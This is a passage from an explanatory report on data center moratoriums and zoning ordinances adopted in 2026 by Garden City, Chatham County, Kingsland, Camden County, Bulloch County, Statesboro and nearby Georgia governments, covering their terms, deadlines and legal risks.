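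The idea seems to have come from city hall rather than public pressure. At a work session before the meeting, City Manager Rhonda Ferrell said six months should be enough because the city had already started researching data centers. She told the council that staff and the planning commission would use the time to review their effects and consider changes to the zoning code. Six months is just over the 180-day minimum the AI Now Institute recommends.

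Few residents attended, and only one, Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, commented. He praised the council and said he expected more data centers to come to the coast. He said data centers were "not an abstract possibility in this region anymore" and cited Kingsland, near the Florida line, which had received the Georgia coast's first full data center application in late April.

### What Garden City's resolution covers

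Garden City's council barred staff from accepting, processing, reviewing or issuing new applications to establish, build or expand a data center in any zoning district. It set no minimum size, so a 9 MW data center that Savannah could process under its existing code would have to wait in Garden City.

According to Curl of Savannah Agenda, the resolution applies to buildings that house servers and related equipment, including those used for AI processing and "digital asset mining". Such mining usually means running computers around the clock to earn cryptocurrency. Some miners put their machines in shipping containers next to a substation, and naming the activity in the resolution makes it harder for them to argue that the containers are not a data center.

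The resolution exempts:

- existing data centers
- complete applications that developers had already submitted
- server rooms that are incidental to a business, school or government building

The exemption for existing data centers probably protects only their current operations, since the council explicitly paused applications for expansion. Savannah, by contrast, allows expansions that stay below 10 MW.

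Garden City also treats pending applications more generously than Savannah, which holds them until its moratorium ends. That approach lowers the risk of lawsuits over vested rights, though the city could still face disputes over whether an application was complete on 15 June.

Garden City's paused approvals include zoning permits, building permits, conditional-use permits, variances and business licenses, which aren't on Savannah's list. Including licenses could matter if a company leased a room that already had enough power and cooling. The company might be able to install servers there without a building permit, but it would still need a license to operate in Garden City.

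### Jobs and industrial land

Garden City's council, like Savannah's, cited demand on the electrical grid, water for cooling, and noise from cooling equipment and backup generators. It also noted that the zoning code did not define data centers. Garden City further cited data centers' "limited job creation relative to their physical footprint," a reason Savannah did not state directly.

That reason matters in a small city beside a busy port, where a data center could take land that a warehouse or factory would otherwise use. OpenAI's agreement in Effingham requires 400 jobs in 4 million square feet of buildings, or one per 10,000 square feet. Staffing at large warehouses varies widely, but one worker per 1,000 to 3,000 square feet is a reasonable rough range.

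| Use of a 200,000-square-foot building | Approximate number of jobs |
|---|---|
| Data center, at the ratio OpenAI's agreement requires | 20 |
| Warehouse | 70 to 200 |

Data centers compare much better with warehouses on tax revenue. OpenAI's expected payments in Effingham average $58 million a year, or about $14.50 per square foot of building, which is many times what an ordinary warehouse would pay, even though OpenAI would be taxed at half the normal rate. A small data center with older equipment would bring in much less than an AI campus, but a city that wanted revenue more than jobs could reasonably prefer either one to a warehouse. The jobs argument is therefore a good reason to limit which industrial land data centers may use, but a weak reason to ban them entirely.

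The grid and water arguments are also weak for the smallest projects, so the best defense of Garden City's approach is practical. The city's code did not define data centers of any size, and the city could write a definition in a few months without first debating a size threshold.

### The December deadline

If the resolution took effect on the day of the vote, Garden City's moratorium ends around 15 December 2026. To adopt permanent zoning rules by then, the city would have had to advertise a hearing by 30 November. It is unclear whether it did so, or whether the council plans to extend the moratorium. A vote to extend it on the third Monday of December, the 21st, would come about six days too late.

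If the pause expires without new rules, developers can apply under the old code, and staff will have to decide how to classify a data center. The Shadowbox lawsuit in DeKalb County arose from that question.

Three days after Garden City's vote, neighboring Port Wentworth extended a moratorium unrelated to data centers, adding six months to its pause on rezoning land for housing, Curl reported.

Few developers would bother to sue over Garden City's pause when it is about to end, but the procedure would matter more if the council extended it. If the city did not advertise a hearing in June, it would have to rely on *Roswell*, in which the court exempted a one-month pause from the hearing requirement. A developer could argue that six months is too long for that exemption. The council could protect a longer pause by holding an advertised hearing first, as Forsyth County did.

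### Bloomingdale

Bloomingdale is a small city in western Chatham County, next to Pooler. On 25 August, Van Brimmer named it among the "industrial-heavy jurisdictions" near Savannah that had temporarily banned data centers in recent months. The date, vote, length and scope of its moratorium remain unclear.

The Bloomingdale council probably acted after Garden City's. The Current GA's June report on the Garden City vote listed earlier measures in Port Wentworth, Rincon and Camden County, but not Bloomingdale. That would put Bloomingdale's decision between mid-June and late August. If its pause also lasts six months, it will end between mid-December and late February.

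A moratorium on every data center would stop a small operator from moving into part of a warehouse, but one with a 10 MW threshold might not. Landowners would need the text from the city to know which applies.

### Chatham County shortens a 12-month proposal

In late August, Chatham County's 7th District commissioner, Dean Kicklighter, proposed a 12-month moratorium on large data centers. The commission approved a 155-day version on 11 September, according to Direct Message News, which cites a local report by The Current. The Current GA's public meeting calendar, *Effingham meetings to divvy OpenAI money* (2026), lists a commission meeting for 9:30 that morning.

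Chatham County's moratorium covers data centers of 10 MW or more in the unincorporated area and restricts converting warehouses and industrial space. The commissioners wanted more information about electricity, water, land use and effects on nearby development before they wrote permanent rules. The breakdown of their vote is unclear.

Direct Message News is a weak source for the finer details. Its article refers to "a year of review" and a "draft ordinance", apparently left over from coverage of Kicklighter's proposal. It also says the pause does not affect projects already in the pipeline. If that is right, the county is more lenient than Savannah, but the statement may describe the draft rather than the version that passed.

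No public explanation for the shorter period has emerged. The most likely explanation is that the commissioners wanted to match Savannah, whose council had chosen 155 days two weeks earlier. Similar end dates make it easier for the city and county to write compatible rules, so a developer gains little by moving across the boundary. A shorter pause is also easier to defend in court, because any extension of Kicklighter's 12 months would have passed the one-year mark in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

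In exchange, the commissioners accepted a pause less than half as long as Kicklighter wanted. Other governments that acted in the same few weeks chose longer pauses. Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a nine-month pause on 24 August, and the North Carolina city of Hendersonville adopted a one-year pause on 3 September.

Kicklighter has said the commission could extend the pause if it still lacks information when the moratorium expires in February 2027. The ordinance limits how long an extension can last, but the exact limit is unclear. Counting 11 September as the first day, the 155-day moratorium ends on 12 February. To have permanent rules in place by then, the county would have to advertise a hearing by 28 January, the day Savannah's moratorium is due to expire. If the county copied Savannah's limit of one extension of up to 60 days, its pause could last until 13 April.

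### Whether the county copied Savannah

The county commission probably used Savannah's ordinance as a model. The strongest evidence is that both measures last 155 days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because governments usually choose round periods such as six months or a year. Both also have a 10 MW threshold, a separate restriction on conversions and a limit on extensions. Savannah had attached the full text of its ordinance to the agenda for 27 August, so county staff had access to it at least two weeks before the commission voted.

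The two measures may still differ. The county may have changed or dropped Savannah's 200,000-square-foot minimum for conversions, or its rules for adding together the loads of separate data centers. If the county copied Savannah's text closely, it also copied the contradiction over whether a data center under 10 MW can go into a large warehouse.

The same threshold also exposes the county to an objection raised in Durham, where Commissioner Larissa Williamson said her county would have trouble verifying limits on electrical use because it does not control electricity. Savannah's ordinance partly avoids this problem because staff can check the design load before issuing a permit. After a data center opens, a local government would probably need the utility's records to know whether the load had grown past 10 MW.

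Another Durham commissioner, Nida Allam, cast the only vote against that county's pause because it exempted smaller facilities. Chatham County's resolution also exempts smaller facilities, but Garden City's does not.

### Pooler and the gaps that remain

Pooler is the second-largest city in Chatham County, after Savannah, and has many of the warehouses that serve the port. It does not seem to have adopted a data center moratorium. In August, Van Brimmer did not name it among the governments with pauses. In September, Direct Message News treated Pooler's rules as an open question that would affect how much the county's moratorium achieved.

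Pooler has instead been working on impact fees, which are one-time charges on new development that help pay for the roads, pipes and other public works it needs. In June, city officials expected to bring the fee ordinance to the council for adoption in July, Curl reported. The fees would apply citywide, not only to data centers. They could help cover the cost of serving a large campus, but they would not limit its noise or give the council a vote on whether to allow it.

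The county's other small cities are less likely sites for data centers. Tybee Island is a beach town, and Thunderbolt is a riverside community with little room for a large industrial campus.

Annexation is a more serious gap in the county's moratorium. An owner of unincorporated land next to Pooler or Port Wentworth could avoid the moratorium if the city agreed to annex the land, but would still need suitable zoning there.

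The moratoriums also end at different times:

| Government | Date of vote | Last day without an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Garden City | 15 June 2026 | About 15 December 2026 |
| Bloomingdale | By 25 August 2026 | Unclear |
| Savannah | 27 August 2026 | 28 January 2027, if the mayor signed on the day of the vote |
| Chatham County | 11 September 2026 | 12 February 2027 |

Garden City, which has the strictest known pause of the four, would therefore start taking applications again about six weeks before Savannah unless it extends the pause or adopts new rules. At that point, developers of large projects still could not apply in Savannah or the unincorporated county.

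## Camden County and Kingsland

Camden County, at the Florida line, paused data centers on 5 May 2026, six weeks before Garden City and eleven weeks before OpenAI announced its Effingham campus. Camden's moratorium was apparently the first on the coast, since Bulloch County, which had acted in February, lies well inland. Kingsland, a city in Camden County, planned to vote on its own pause on 11 May. By then a Florida businessman had asked Kingsland to open 682 acres to industry, and the city was reconsidering the data center ordinance it had adopted in March.

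### Kingsland's March ordinance

Kingsland's mayor and council adopted Ordinance No. 2026-03 on 9 March. It sorted data centers by size, from "minor" facilities to "major" data centers and campuses. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, from a Jacksonville television station, lists the main requirements:

- Major data centers could go only on land zoned for light or heavy industry, and each needed a special permit.
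- They had to stay 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases, with a 100-foot buffer beside non-industrial land.
- Developers had to use closed-loop cooling and document their water use.
- Noise limits applied by day and by night, and the city restricted generator testing.
- Developers had to submit plans for power, water, sewers, stormwater and the phases of construction.

On paper, this gave Kingsland much more control than Effingham County had over OpenAI, because the city would have reviewed each major project.

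The setback would have done little to limit a very large site. If 682 acres formed a square with houses on every side, a 500-foot setback would still leave about 455 acres in the middle. The cooling rule also allowed heavy water use, because a closed-loop system can still release its heat by evaporating water in a cooling tower.

The larger weakness was the city's process for adopting the ordinance, which critics said might have violated state laws on public meetings, The Current reported. That was a risk even for residents who liked the rules, because a court can void a zoning ordinance over a procedural mistake. A developer that disliked the special permit or the noise limits could have challenged the ordinance on those grounds.

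### The request to rezone 682 acres

In late April, two requests involving land owned by V V Farm Inc. and Sapling Farms LLC appeared on the agenda for the 4 May meeting of Kingsland's planning and zoning board. The agenda listed Kirk Tovey, a Jacksonville businessman, as the person behind both companies. Most of the land was former paper company timberland beside Interstate 95, with overhead power lines but little other infrastructure, according to The Current GA.

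| Parcel | Location | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 536 acres | Inside Kingsland, west of I-95 | Rezone from a forestry category to light industrial |
| 146 acres | Unincorporated Camden County, on Laurel Island Parkway | Annex into Kingsland as light industrial land |

Tovey's companies wanted an industrial park that could include data centers. They do not seem to have published an electrical load. Among other Georgia projects, Project Sail in Coweta County would draw about 1.1 MW per acre and OpenAI's campus about 2.3 MW. At those densities, 682 acres could hold between 740 MW and nearly 1,600 MW of data centers. The real figure could have been much lower, since Tovey might have used part of the land for something else.

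Under the March ordinance, Tovey would have needed the special permit as well as the rezoning to build a major data center. If a court had thrown out the ordinance after the council rezoned the land, the city might have lost that second chance to refuse the project, depending on whether the older code allowed data centers in light industrial districts.

### The submarine base asks for a delay

Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay, near Kingsland, is the East Coast home of the Navy's Ohio-class submarines, most of which carry Trident nuclear missiles. On Friday 1 May its commander, Captain William Dull, wrote to Kingsland's mayor, C. Grayson Day Jr., asking the city to postpone Tovey's requests. He wanted time for his staff to investigate the effects on the base and coordinate with the city. The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026) quotes the letter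 at length and calls the plea unusual.

Dull's first concern was that a data center's water use could affect the area's aquifers. With evaporative cooling, which uses roughly 125,000 gallons a day for every 10 MW, a 740 MW data center would use more than 9 million gallons a day. Dull's concern was therefore reasonable, but nobody could judge how serious the problem was without knowing the project's size and cooling design.

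He also feared that the electric system could not handle the load without raising costs or making the supply unstable for residents and the base. Whether he was right also depended on a number that was not public. Kingsland could have asked for the power studies that its ordinance required.

His third concern was the project's scale, which he said threatened ecosystems where "dredging is already a strain on mission critical operations." The Navy's submarines reach the Atlantic through a dredged channel. Dull did not explain the connection in the passages The Current quoted, but he may have worried that soil from a cleared site would wash into nearby waterways and add to the silt.

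As base commander, Dull had no vote on city zoning, and he asked only for a delay. But the county depends on the base for jobs, so the council could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of growth.

Day replied on Facebook that he valued the base's input and that Kingsland put all such requests "under close scrutiny." He did not agree to a delay. He also wrote that residents had responded in overwhelming numbers and that the council would give their views strong consideration. The Current attributes the last statement to Dull, but the writer speaks for the council and its constituents, so the mayor evidently wrote it.

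On Monday 4 May, hours before the planning board was due to meet, the city announced that the applicant had withdrawn both requests. It gave no reason, and Tovey did not immediately say whether he would try again. Dull's letter and the local opposition probably both contributed to the withdrawal. The city was also preparing to stop processing data center applications for 90 days, which gave him a practical reason to wait. When a local government defeats a rezoning, Georgia law generally bars it from considering the same land again for at least six months. Tovey avoided that risk by withdrawing before a vote.

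### Kingsland's apology and the 11 May meeting

In a public notice around the same time, Kingsland said "more work needs to be done before the ordinance moves forward." City staff had questioned how the ordinance fit with the rest of the zoning code and whether the city should have taken more procedural steps before adopting it. City Manager Lee Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight." It is unclear which step the city missed.

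Spell recommended that the council adopt a moratorium on 11 May. The draft resolution would suspend the March ordinance for 90 days while the city consults residents and considers amendments. During that time, staff would stop accepting or processing applications specific to data centers. News4JAX's *‘We will be back’* (2026) reports that residents rallied as the city reconsidered its rules.

The order to stop processing applications was essential because suspending the ordinance alone would have removed the special permit requirement, the setbacks and the noise limits while leaving developers free to apply.

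Kingsland's council evidently approved a pause. On 15 June, Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles told Garden City's council that the late-April application in Kingsland had "led to a moratorium from the city," The Current GA reported. The vote count and the final length are unclear. If Kingsland adopted the draft unchanged on 11 May, the pause ended around 9 August.

Beauvais was probably right that the application prompted the moratorium, but the city also had a legal reason to act. It would have needed to deal with the defective procedure even if Tovey had never applied.

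The draft had two weaknesses. First, according to News4JAX, it stopped only applications "specific" to data centers. Tovey had asked for light industrial zoning for a park that could also hold other businesses. If he had removed the reference to data centers and reapplied, staff might have had to process the request. The new zoning could then have outlasted the pause.

Second, a suspended ordinance normally takes effect again when the suspension ends. Unless the council readopted the rules with the proper notice and hearing, they would have returned in August with the same procedural problem. Ninety days was long enough to fix that, but it was a tighter schedule if the council also wanted to rewrite the rules on power, water and noise.

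### How Camden County's nine months became six

The push for the county's moratorium began before Tovey's plans became public. Residents asked the county commission for one at a meeting in early March, according to Citizen Portal's *Residents urge Camden County to place moratorium on data centers* (2026), an AI-written summary. One of them, Ben Goff, a candidate for the commission, wanted a pause until the county had written an ordinance. Another speaker, Rick Manning, recommended design and construction rules to protect waterways. He said cleaner designs existed but cost more, so the county would have to enforce the rules. The commissioners took no formal action on the request that night.

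Commissioner Cody Smith later wrote a three-page moratorium resolution, which was supposed to go on the April agenda. He told The Current that the commissioners were instead stuck with a "rushed-through" data center ordinance that needed work. The original plan may explain why the moratorium is sometimes dated to April. The commissioners adopted it on Tuesday, 5 May, according to The Current's report on the meeting. The Current's *Coastal Navigator* (2026), a calendar of public meetings published the day before, also lists the vote for that evening.

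The two published lengths are also compatible. The proposal was still for nine months the day before the meeting, and the commissioners adopted six. It is unclear why they shortened it or how the vote split.

The commissioners also removed sections 4, 5, 6 and 7 from the draft. It is unclear what those sections said. Local governments often use the later sections of a moratorium to list exemptions, set up appeals or tell staff what to study. Removing an exemption for pending applications would have made the moratorium stricter, while removing a section that allowed an extension may only have left that decision for later. A landowner would need both the draft and the signed resolution to know what changed.

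Smith argued for a pause because Camden had no zoning or planning for anything that needed so many resources. He compared the moratorium to "hitting the emergency button" and wanted advice from people who understood data centers, but not from consultants who make a living by bringing them to communities. He also said he ultimately could not say no to data centers. Fayetteville's ban suggests that a Georgia government may have more freedom than that, though a total ban gives a developer more grounds for a lawsuit than a set of limits does.

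Commissioner Ben Casey pointed out before the vote that the county's measure would not affect the cities. This was a serious limitation because 536 of the 682 acres that Tovey's companies wanted to develop were already inside Kingsland. The county's moratorium could have covered only the other 146, and Kingsland could have removed even those from the county's control by annexing them.

### Project Apex

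A speaker at the March commission meeting said the county's development authority was actively recruiting a data center in an effort called "Project Apex." The speaker said limits on water and utilities had already affected the choice of site and urged the county to regulate data centers through code enforcement or water permits.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of one person's remarks, and the summary carries a warning that it may contain errors. The company, the proposed site and the outcome are unclear. The basic claim is plausible, because development authorities routinely use code names for employers they are recruiting, as Effingham's did with OpenAI.

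Apex may have been an early name for Tovey's proposal, which became public about seven weeks later. But no firm evidence links the two, and the authority could have been recruiting a different company for a different site. If the speaker was right, the authority was pursuing a data center while county commissioners still had no rules for one.

### Where the rules stand in December

Camden County's moratorium was in force in late July, when The Current mentioned it while covering OpenAI's announcement. Van Brimmer listed it again on 25 August. The six months, counted from the day of the vote, ended on 4 November.

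The county did not have permanent rules ready by then. *Pressure builds around Camden data center rules* (Lee, 2026) reported on 7 December that county officials were reviewing a 33-page draft ordinance to regulate data centers. It is unclear whether the commissioners extended the moratorium in the meantime or let it lapse. The nine-month version would have lasted until early February 2027 and covered the whole review.

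If the moratorium lapsed, a developer could file an application before the new rules pass and claim a vested right to have it reviewed under the existing code. If the commissioners extended the moratorium, they have more time to finish the draft rules, but a further extension becomes harder to justify the longer that takes.

Kingsland's position is even less certain. Neither The Current's July article nor Van Brimmer's August list includes the city among the places with a moratorium. These omissions are only weak evidence that its pause had ended, because a 90-day pause adopted on 11 May would still have been in effect in July, when The Current's article omitted the city. It is also unclear whether the council extended the pause, readopted the March ordinance with better procedure or replaced it.

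Lee describes the county's draft as following Tovey's proposal for a 700-acre data center, so the proposal is still relevant to the debate seven months after he withdrew it. It is unclear whether he has filed a new application. If he still wants to build on the same land beside I-95, Kingsland's rules will matter more than the county's 33-page draft, because most of the site is inside the city.

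## Bulloch County and Statesboro

Bulloch County has had a moratorium on data centers in its unincorporated area since February 2026, and on 1 December its commissioners extended it for another six months. The moratorium does not apply in Statesboro, the county seat, which adopted rules for data centers in June and rezoned land for one in August.

On 17 February, the Bulloch County commissioners adopted their pause. At a work session the same day, Statesboro council members gave staff informal approval to write an ordinance allowing data centers.

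### The first 90 days

Bulloch County commissioners voted 6–0 to pause data center permits for 90 days. *Bulloch Commissioners to Consider Moratoriums for Rezoning Applications, Data Centers* (Szilagyi, 2026) describes the resolution's purpose as deciding whether to allow data centers and, if so, under what standards. No developer had applied, but Chairman David Bennett, who had asked for the pause, expected one to come because of the growth around the port of Savannah.

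The commissioners voted before their public work session on data centers, where a Georgia Power manager answered questions about those with very large electrical loads. Bennett admitted that this looked like "putting the cart ahead of the horse," according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch imposes 90-day freezes on data centers and all residential rezoning*. He wanted the commissioners and the public to have time to learn about data centers before the county drafted any zoning.

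Bulloch County scheduled a public hearing for 5 May, shortly before its first 90-day pause ended. Forsyth County, in the *Carson* case, had also held a hearing after imposing an emergency pause. Bulloch's first pause was about three times as long as the one in *Roswell*, so a developer might have argued that it required a hearing, but the May hearing made that argument much less useful.

### The May hearing and the vote to pursue a ban

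Speakers at the hearing supported the pause for different reasons. Frank Bedell, a candidate for the commission, wanted no data centers at all, "not later, not after studies." Molly Nagy worried about water use and pollution. Frank Davis, a retired surgeon who advises the county on groundwater, thought good rules could protect the environment and still let the county collect tax revenue. He praised a draft ordinance that the county's planning director, James Pope, had written.

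Commissioner Toby Conner, who faced a primary challenge from Bedell two weeks later, said the county should skip the moratorium and "just put the flat 'no' on this." Commissioner Ray Davis feared that a data center's power lines would lead to eminent domain, the forced purchase of private land.

Bennett was undecided. He argued that a data center could raise a lot of tax from a small piece of land, citing a $40 billion project on 150 acres as an example, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026). The Georgia Virtue's *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium* (2026) puts the project in his example at $20 billion. Either figure is optimistic, since OpenAI plans to spend $20 billion on about 1,400 acres in Effingham.

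County Attorney Jeff Akins told the commissioners that they could not ban data centers just by voting to do so that night. A ban might require a zoning amendment, which would first need public notice and a recommendation from the planning and zoning board. Pope estimated that this would take two to three months. Akins added that the code arguably already excluded data centers because it did not mention them, but that the county would have to deal with its existing rules for cryptocurrency mining, which he considered a type of data center.

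With one member absent, the commissioners then voted 5–0 to extend the moratorium to 31 December unless they adopted new zoning or ended it sooner. In a second 5–0 vote, they told staff to begin an amendment prohibiting data centers.

### How the ban failed

By July, staff and the planning and zoning board had proposed removing the code's cryptocurrency mining rules and every reference that could permit a data center, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch County scrubbing data center, crypto possibilities from zoning regs* (2026). The amendment would have closed the opening Akins had pointed out. An express prohibition would be safer still, because deleting references only leaves the code with no rule on data centers.

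On 4 August the commissioners voted 3–2 to postpone the proposed ban for about 30 days, according to Direct Message News' *Bulloch County, Georgia did not reject a data center ban* (2026). Two weeks later Pope presented an alternative, an overlay zone that would allow data centers with restrictions in certain parts of the county. On 1 September the commissioners rejected the ban 4–3, with Bennett breaking the tie.

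It is unclear why the board changed course between its May and August votes. In that period, OpenAI announced its campus nearby, which gave both Bennett's argument about revenue and the opponents' case a local example.

Commissioner Nick Newkirk, who had made the May motion for a ban, brought a loudspeaker to the September meeting and set it on the dais. He measured 60 decibels at the back of the room, about the level he had measured near Colossus 2, an AI data center in Memphis, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). That is about as loud as conversation, and although tolerable in a meeting, it would be unpleasant outside a bedroom at night. Colossus 2 is enormous, so the demonstration was a better argument for noise limits than for banning small data centers.

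### A citizens' committee and another six months

After rejecting the ban, the commissioners planned a working group of 21 citizens. The committee had 15 members, recruited by five of the commissioners, when it first met on 27 October. The Statesboro Herald's *County Data Center Committee convenes, seeks moratorium extension as a priority* (2026) reported that the members chose Frank Davis as chair and made a longer moratorium one of their priorities.

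On 1 December, after another public hearing, the commissioners extended the pause for six months by a vote of 3–0, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). The three commissioners who took part, including Newkirk and Ray Davis, were the minimum needed to hold a vote.

If the extension begins when the old deadline passes, the moratorium will last until about 30 June 2027. Its total length would be more than 16 months, over twice Savannah's limit and well past the one-year mark in *Tahoe-Sierra*. The county can point to its hearings and committee, but it has had a staff draft since at least May, so a developer could reasonably ask why it needs so long.

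The commissioners still have to choose between a ban and something like Pope's overlay zone. Pope estimates an amendment would take two to three months, so they would need to start by about the end of March to finish before the pause ends. Otherwise, the cryptocurrency provision would still be in the code when the pause ends.

### What Statesboro allows

Mayor Jonathan McCollar said his first reaction had been that the city did not want data centers. In January he and other city officials visited three near Atlanta. The largest was Meta's campus near Social Circle, which has 970,000 square feet of buildings. They saw it from outside, and McCollar said they heard no sound from it. That is weak evidence about noise, because cooling equipment has less work to do in January than in July.

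The planning commission unanimously recommended an ordinance that would have allowed campuses of up to 200 acres. The council cut the maximum to 50 acres in May, held a second hearing and adopted the ordinance on 2 June by a vote of 3–1. These are the main terms in the text published by the City of Statesboro (2026):

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Site | 10 to 50 acres |
| Location | Office, highway commercial, light industrial or mixed-use districts |
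| Approval | A special-use permit for every project |
| Setbacks | 75 feet from residential zoning, schools, parks and similar places; 60 feet from other property lines |
| Height | 65 feet |
| Water | City water and sewer, with closed-loop cooling or recycled or non-drinking water |
| Noise | 50 decibels, or 70 on a scale that counts low-pitched sound more fully |
| Generator tests | Weekdays from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m., for up to an hour |

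The special-use permit is the city's strongest control over data centers. City Manager Charles Penny told residents that the council could adopt the ordinance and still refuse every data center. The ordinance also bans "hyperscale" facilities, which it describes as generally being campuses of more than 50 acres. A business can have a server room without a special-use permit if the room takes up no more than 15% of its building.

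Statesboro limits the acreage of a data center site but not its electrical load. At the density of OpenAI's campus, about 2.3 MW per acre, a 50-acre site could draw 115 MW, more than 11 times the threshold in Savannah's moratorium. Statesboro doesn't cap water use either, though developers must submit a plan that includes average and peak consumption.

Savannah's moratorium specifically targets warehouse conversions, whereas Statesboro can waive its lot size, setback and buffer rules for a data center in an existing building that meets the noise and water requirements. Statesboro officials have repeatedly suggested a former Winn-Dixie shopping center that has long been vacant. Reusing it would fill the vacancy without clearing land, but the waiver could put cooling equipment closer to neighbors.

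The noise rule covers low-pitched sound, which many cities' limits leave out. It applies at the property line of a home, school or other sensitive place. If the existing background noise is above the limit, a data center can be as loud as the background, so people beside a busy road get less protection.

It may be difficult to run a data center in Statesboro on generators fueled by city gas. A developer needs a letter from the city's utilities director confirming that gas is available, and Penny said on the day of the vote that the system was already at capacity, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*.

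### Community benefits and the case against the ordinance

The community-benefit terms are looser than the site rules. An applicant must either show that its project will benefit Statesboro's economy or pay for or build neighborhood improvements related to the project's impact. The ordinance sets no amount for these improvements, and a developer with a favorable economic study may owe nothing under this clause.

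A developer must also provide either a financial guarantee, such as a bond, or a plan for removing its equipment when the data center closes. A plan alone would be of little use if the owner went bankrupt. The council could ask for the bond when it considers a permit.

At the June hearing, business owner Noel Burnsed asked why the city was considering an ordinance when no one was "knocking at your door." McCollar said he liked to plan ahead and had wanted to gather information before deciding. He estimated that a smaller data center could bring in about $2 million a year in taxes, which would ease the burden on residents. Councilmember John Riggs said the ordinance put the city "in the driver's seat."

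Kiki Cannon, a resident, objected that officials had relied on companies with an interest in data centers and had not mentioned consulting academics or independent economists. Another resident, Stephen McDaniel, suspected that the city had suggested 200 acres to make 50 seem modest. He also worried that Statesboro would annex county land for a data center. Shari Barr, who cast the only vote against the ordinance, said she still did not know enough, especially about water and wastewater.

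Burnsed's question seems more pertinent in hindsight. The Statesboro Herald reported at the time that no developer had formally proposed a data center by 2 June. But the newspaper's later report, *Burkhalter data center forecast, by DABC-ordered study, to bring $1.2B investment* (2026), said that city officials had been thinking about a particular project since May or earlier.

### The Burkhalter Road rezoning

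That project was a two-story data center of about 230,000 square feet at 6539 Burkhalter Road, just inside the city limits. The developer, 4AM Development LLC, asked the city to rezone 26.49 acres from high-density residential to office and business. On 4 August the planning commission voted 5–1 to recommend approval with conditions.

About 100 people protested outside City Hall on 18 August, and the meeting inside was standing room only. The council approved the rezoning 3–2, with McCollar breaking the tie, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Mayor and council approve rezoning for Burkhalter data center by 3-2 vote* (2026). One of the council's five seats had become vacant earlier in the year. Savannah's council adopted its moratorium nine days later.

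According to Govly's *08 18 26 Council Meeting* (2026), a machine-written summary, opponents raised concerns about the environment, property values, surveillance and neighborhood character, and the council approved the request with staff recommendations. It is unclear what those recommendations were or whether they matched the planning commission's conditions.

The main argument for the project was financial. A study ordered by the county's development authority projected that the developers and the eventual user would invest $1.2 billion over ten years. Bulloch County would share in the tax revenue because county property taxes also apply inside cities. It would also share some costs. In February, before the rezoning request, the county had agreed to pay half the cost of improving Burkhalter Road, where housing growth had already increased traffic.

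The investment figure also suggests that this would be more than an ordinary office-sized server building. It comes to about $5,200 per square foot, close to the $5,000 for OpenAI's campus. At OpenAI's power density, the building would draw 184 MW. At a lower density of 150 watts per square foot, it would still draw about 35 MW. The developer does not appear to have published a load, but Savannah's moratorium would almost certainly have delayed a new building of this kind.

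Setbacks are especially important because the site is small. If the land were square, each side would be about 1,070 feet long. The 500-foot setback in Kingsland's March ordinance, applied on every side, would leave about an eighth of an acre to build on. Statesboro's 75-foot setback would leave most of it usable.

### The permit, the lawsuit and the petition

Even after the rezoning, 4AM Development needs a special-use permit to build, which requires another public hearing and a council vote. On 1 September Penny said the city would not consider a permit until it knew who would use the data center, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Penny* (2026). The ordinance does not contain that requirement, so it applies only as long as officials keep to it. The city does not appear to have granted a permit.

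Eleven residents and the nonprofit Coastal Communities United asked the Bulloch County Superior Court on 17 September to reverse the rezoning, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Eleven citizens and nonprofit group file legal challenge* (2026). If they win, the land would presumably return to residential zoning, where the ordinance does not allow data centers. The court does not appear to have ruled.

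The Statesboro Herald's *Group called Protect Statesboro plans petition for election* (2026) reported that another group, Protect Statesboro, had begun collecting signatures by early October for a referendum to repeal the data center ordinance. It is unclear how many signatures the group has gathered.

Repealing the ordinance could backfire on opponents, because it would remove the special-use permit requirement, the noise limits and the ban on hyperscale campuses without reversing the rezoning. The Burkhalter land would still be zoned for offices, and 4AM Development could argue that a data center is a kind of office, as Birmingham, Alabama, once classified them. The city could answer that its code doesn't allow uses it doesn't mention. Opponents would be safer asking the council to replace the ordinance with an express ban on data centers, or to refuse the permit.

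## Port Wentworth, Rincon and Glynn County: zoning rules without a pause

Port Wentworth, Rincon and Glynn County wrote permanent rules for data centers between December 2025 and April 2026 without first pausing applications. All three finished before OpenAI announced its Effingham campus in July. In Port Wentworth and Glynn, elected officials went ahead with the rules after their planning commissions had unanimously advised against them.

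### Port Wentworth's four weeks

Port Wentworth has about 15,000 people and lies between Savannah and Effingham County. The City of Port Wentworth's *Regular City Council Minutes* (2025) record that on 20 November 2025 the council added a zoning amendment on data centers to its agenda at the start of a meeting that two of its six members missed. The council adopted the rules on 18 December. Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles complained that the full text had been available only since 12 December and asked why the city was rushing a major ordinance through the holidays.

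The planning commission considered the ordinance on 15 December. About 30 residents attended, and roughly half spoke, all against data centers. City Attorney Scott Robichaux told them repeatedly that the amendment "is not an approval of data centers" and said the city had no signed agreement for one. All seven commissioners who voted rejected the ordinance, The Current GA reported. Patrick Donovan, a commissioner and real estate agent, feared that people living near a data center would be unable to sell their homes.

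The commission's vote was advisory. On 18 December the council adopted a revised version 4–1, according to the City of Port Wentworth's *Regular City Council Minutes* (2026) for that meeting. Mayor Pro Tem Gabrielle Nelson recused herself. ArtLise Alston-Cone, who voted no, said she did not oppose data centers but wanted rules that distinguished them by size and limited their use of resources. She moved to postpone the vote until February or March, but no one seconded her motion.

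A postponement would have left the decision to a council with a new mayor. The December meeting was the last at which the council would vote under Mayor Gary Norton, and his successor, Tracy Saunders, had welcomed the planning commission's rejection. The council already had a moratorium on rezoning land for housing, which it extended that same evening.

### What Port Wentworth requires

The first draft, in the City of Port Wentworth's *PC Agenda Packet* (2025), contained these terms:

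- Data centers could go only in the I-1 industrial district, where they would be allowed by right.
- Their buildings had to stay 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet if a major road ran between them.
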